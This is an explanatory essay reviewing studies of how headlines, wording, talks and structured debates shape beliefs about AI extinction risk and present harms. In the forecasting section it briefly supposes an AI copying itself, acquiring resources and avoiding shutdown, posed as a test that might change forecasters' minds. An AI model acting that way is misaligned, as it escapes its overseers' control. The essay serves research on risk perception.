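The headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.28 points, equivalent to 28 of every 100 readers moving up by one point. Nearly all ratings of present harms rose slightly or stayed about the same, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

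The exception is the drop of 0.42 points in May, when readers of the extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less. The June experiment was larger and didn't reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value implies that the June result is consistent with a drop of about 0.2 points at most. But the two results differ by more than chance would usually explain. The May participants were half British and rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them, and either difference could have affected the result. The simple average of the two results is a drop of 0.16 on a ten-point scale, and the true effect could easily be zero.

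In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. Yet they expected that a catastrophe, if it happened, would matter only about as much as present harms. Someone picturing the end of humanity would be unlikely to answer this way, so some participants probably had something milder in mind.

Ratings are a weak test of distraction, because a person can give every problem a ten. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked the risks, which forced them to choose, but the published article focuses on the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" reducing alertness to present ones.

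The effect on the public would be smaller than the effect on participants, because the researchers paid participants to read. If only a tenth of the public read such headlines, a rise of 0.28 among readers would raise the national average by less than 0.03.

### Newsrooms, funders and legislatures

Hoes and Gilardi compared extinction headlines with no headlines, so their comparison doesn't show what happens when stories compete for space. Readers can worry about both extinction and biased software, but a newspaper with limited space may run a story about extinction instead of one about biased software. Its readers could then become less informed about present harms, even if the extinction story didn't distract them from those harms.

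The argument that talk of AI doomsday distracts from present risks is stronger when applied to institutions than to readers. Institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks in the present. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

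Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the argument as two premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects on investors, executives, companies and politicians, and the second is that these effects, if they exist, draw attention away from present harms. The table gives their main reply to each of the four claimed effects. Risto Uuk has a stake in the answer because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letters of 2015 and 2023.

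| Claimed effect of talk about existential risk | Reply from Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry |
| It lets technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives already had money and power, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down |
| It helps companies steer discussion towards the future | Companies also respond to present harms that hurt their brand, as Google did when it withdrew a faulty image generator |
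| It leads politicians to write laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophes |

Some of these replies are stronger than others. The researchers found no evidence that fear of extinction had increased investment, but Altman's claim that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding is at least anecdotal evidence that it had. The veto in California shows that the governor wasn't preoccupied with catastrophes, but not what legislators and their staff would otherwise have done with the months they spent on the bill.

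Swoboda and colleagues answer the second premise by arguing that attention isn't always fixed. Someone who starts reading about extinction may go on to read about deepfakes. The researchers accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and abusive text from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about an AI takeover.

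Whether attention has shifted can also depend on how we count it. Suppose a newspaper publishes ten stories about AI a month, nine of them about present harms. After a famous scientist warns of extinction, it publishes twenty a month, fourteen of them about present harms. The share of stories about present harms has fallen from 90% to 70%, but their number has risen from nine to fourteen. To know whether the warning displaced any of that coverage, we would also need to know what the newspaper would have published without it.

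Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on an observational analysis that an AI governance researcher posted on the EA Forum in 2023. It compared Google searches for existential risk with searches for 14 topics and people connected with AI's present harms, after adjusting for general interest in AI. For ten of the 14, the estimated effect was not clearly different from zero. More searches for existential risk were associated with more searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and with fewer searches for copyright and AI ethics.

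Those estimates assume that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search. That assumption fails if, for example, newspapers covered copyright lawsuits in weeks when they had no extinction warnings to report. The researcher acknowledged that the model wasn't accurate and that each piece of evidence was weak.

The check also covered money and policy. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three years. The annual amount rose from $114,000 to about $443,000, just after the spring when warnings of extinction filled the news. President Biden's executive order that autumn covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The British summit fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables about risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international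 bodies and national governments were better placed to handle the rest.

All of this evidence comes from 2023 or earlier, and funders can take years to change their priorities. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were discussing catastrophe at the United Nations, so the competition for officials' time may have become more serious.

Researchers have therefore not yet directly tested the claims about newsrooms, funders and legislatures. To test the claim about legislatures, they could send a briefing about extinction from AI to a randomly chosen half of the legislators in several states, and a briefing about another technology to the rest. They could then count the AI bills each group sponsored over the next year and sort them by the kind of harm they addressed.

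### Wording, warnings and vivid stories

Some critics think the public overestimates AI because journalists and companies describe it in human terms. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review this concern in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and suggest that even the word "says" can encourage readers to imagine that a chatbot intends to communicate something.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid Americans on Prolific between January and May 2026 to read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. About half read a version that described the software in human terms, and the rest read a version that avoided such terms. In the text on language models, for example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how the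 models "think", and the second said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. These groups had 718 participants in total after the researchers excluded people who failed a reading test.

Describing AI in human terms made little difference. On 12 of 13 measures, including whether people could lose control of AI, the evidence favoured no effect, and on the other it was inconclusive. A small effect could still exist, or build up over years of reading.

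Another 97 participants read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, they thought AI was worse for society than before and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors and found that the answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't, and the answers about testing were 37 times more probable. A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change rather than the size of the change, so even a small change can produce a very large Bayes factor.

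The result on loss of human control, the subject closest to the forums' main fear, was inconclusive. The researchers also asked different questions about control and testing before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone. Participants may have seemed less confident in testing partly because the later questions were harder to answer optimistically. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

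Field tested four short passages, with far fewer readers for each, and found only a slight rise in concern among AI experts, too small to distinguish from chance. The two studies had different readers and texts, so their results don't conflict. They are consistent with the idea that people who already know a subject are harder to persuade.

A more elaborate experiment supports the same idea, although it wasn't about AI risk. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a program that helps people write a story about their own lives after some change in the world. In one study, participants imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In another, they imagined that hackers had attacked the satellites they depended on. Other participants read an expert's story about the same subject, or used the program to write about something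 unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The personal stories made both problems feel closer than the experts' stories did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy views differed much more, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. With an effect of 0.54, a random person who had written about satellites would support protecting them more than a random reader of the expert's story would about 65% of the time. On science funding, the views of people who knew little about the subject shifted by 0.32, while the views of people who knew more hardly changed.

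If AI risk works the same way, a vivid scenario such as *AI 2027* could make a catastrophe feel close to readers without changing which laws they support. However, few people have taken sides on satellite security, while extinction from AI was publicly debated by 2026, so the results for science funding may be the better guide.

### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35, and then took audience questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares what 89 audience members thought before and after. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

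| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their estimates more than veterans did, as research on group polarization would predict, and they gained the most confidence in their answers. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up with everyone else. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

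Soares and Kestin ran the study themselves, without randomization or a comparison group. People who have just listened to a speaker may lean towards his answer out of politeness, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. If all 40 had kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

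### Two months of argument between forecasters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The participants who were worried about AI were all specialists in relevant fields. The sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute asked both groups to work together for weeks to find out why they disagreed, a method called adversarial collaboration.

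Participants in the adversarial collaboration each spent between 25 and 100 hours on it, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the group worried about AI risk. Both sides could summarise the other's arguments well, but neither moved much towards the other's view. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

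If sceptics doubted the danger mainly because they didn't know the arguments, 80 hours should have changed their views more. The result also fits poorly with the theory of group polarization, in which a group split evenly between two camps tends to move towards the middle. It fits better with the finding that people's views shift less on questions they have already debated. Many of these participants had heard the arguments before, and the institute had chosen them because they disagreed.

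The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. For each event, they estimated how likely it was and how their forecasts for 2100 would change if it did or didn't happen. One of the most useful questions was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

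Much of the disagreement was about timing. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) pointed out this surprising agreement. A sceptic who puts the risk this century at 0.12% may therefore accept much of the forums' case about powerful AI but expect events to unfold slowly enough for people to respond.

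They also disagreed about how much evidence an extraordinary prediction needs. The sceptics gave more weight to how slowly the world usually changes. These habits of judgement affect many questions besides AI, which may be why arguments about AI did so little to change them.

Small changes in belief are common when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants in such projects said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, therefore present the AI project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration.

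The project followed a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the institute rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments. The people most worried about AI in that tournament overestimated how worried others would be. On the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated how fast AI would advance. Both groups therefore have a reason to expect faster progress, but their similar accuracy gives neither a strong reason to defer to the other about extinction. After the incidents of 2026, it would be worth asking the same 22 people the questions again.

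### Testing the effect of a community

None of these experiments closely resembles spending years on a forum. Forum members choose to come back, and some act on their beliefs by changing careers or giving money, which a rating on a ten-point scale doesn't measure.

No experiment seems to have assigned people to such a community at random. Forcing people to join would be unethical, and paying them to pretend to be members would reveal little. But university AI safety groups that have more applicants than places, as some do at times, could choose among suitable applicants by lottery and survey everyone in the lottery a year later, including those not admitted.

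Such a study would not need to be very large. Suppose that after a year 60% of those admitted considered AI the world's most important problem, compared with 40% of those turned away. About 95 people in each group would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But some rejected applicants would find the forums anyway. If 30% did, and the forums affected them just as much, the difference would shrink to 14 points and each group would need about 195 people. The researchers would also have to find and survey those who quit, because surveying only those who stayed would reintroduce the selection bias that the lottery removed.
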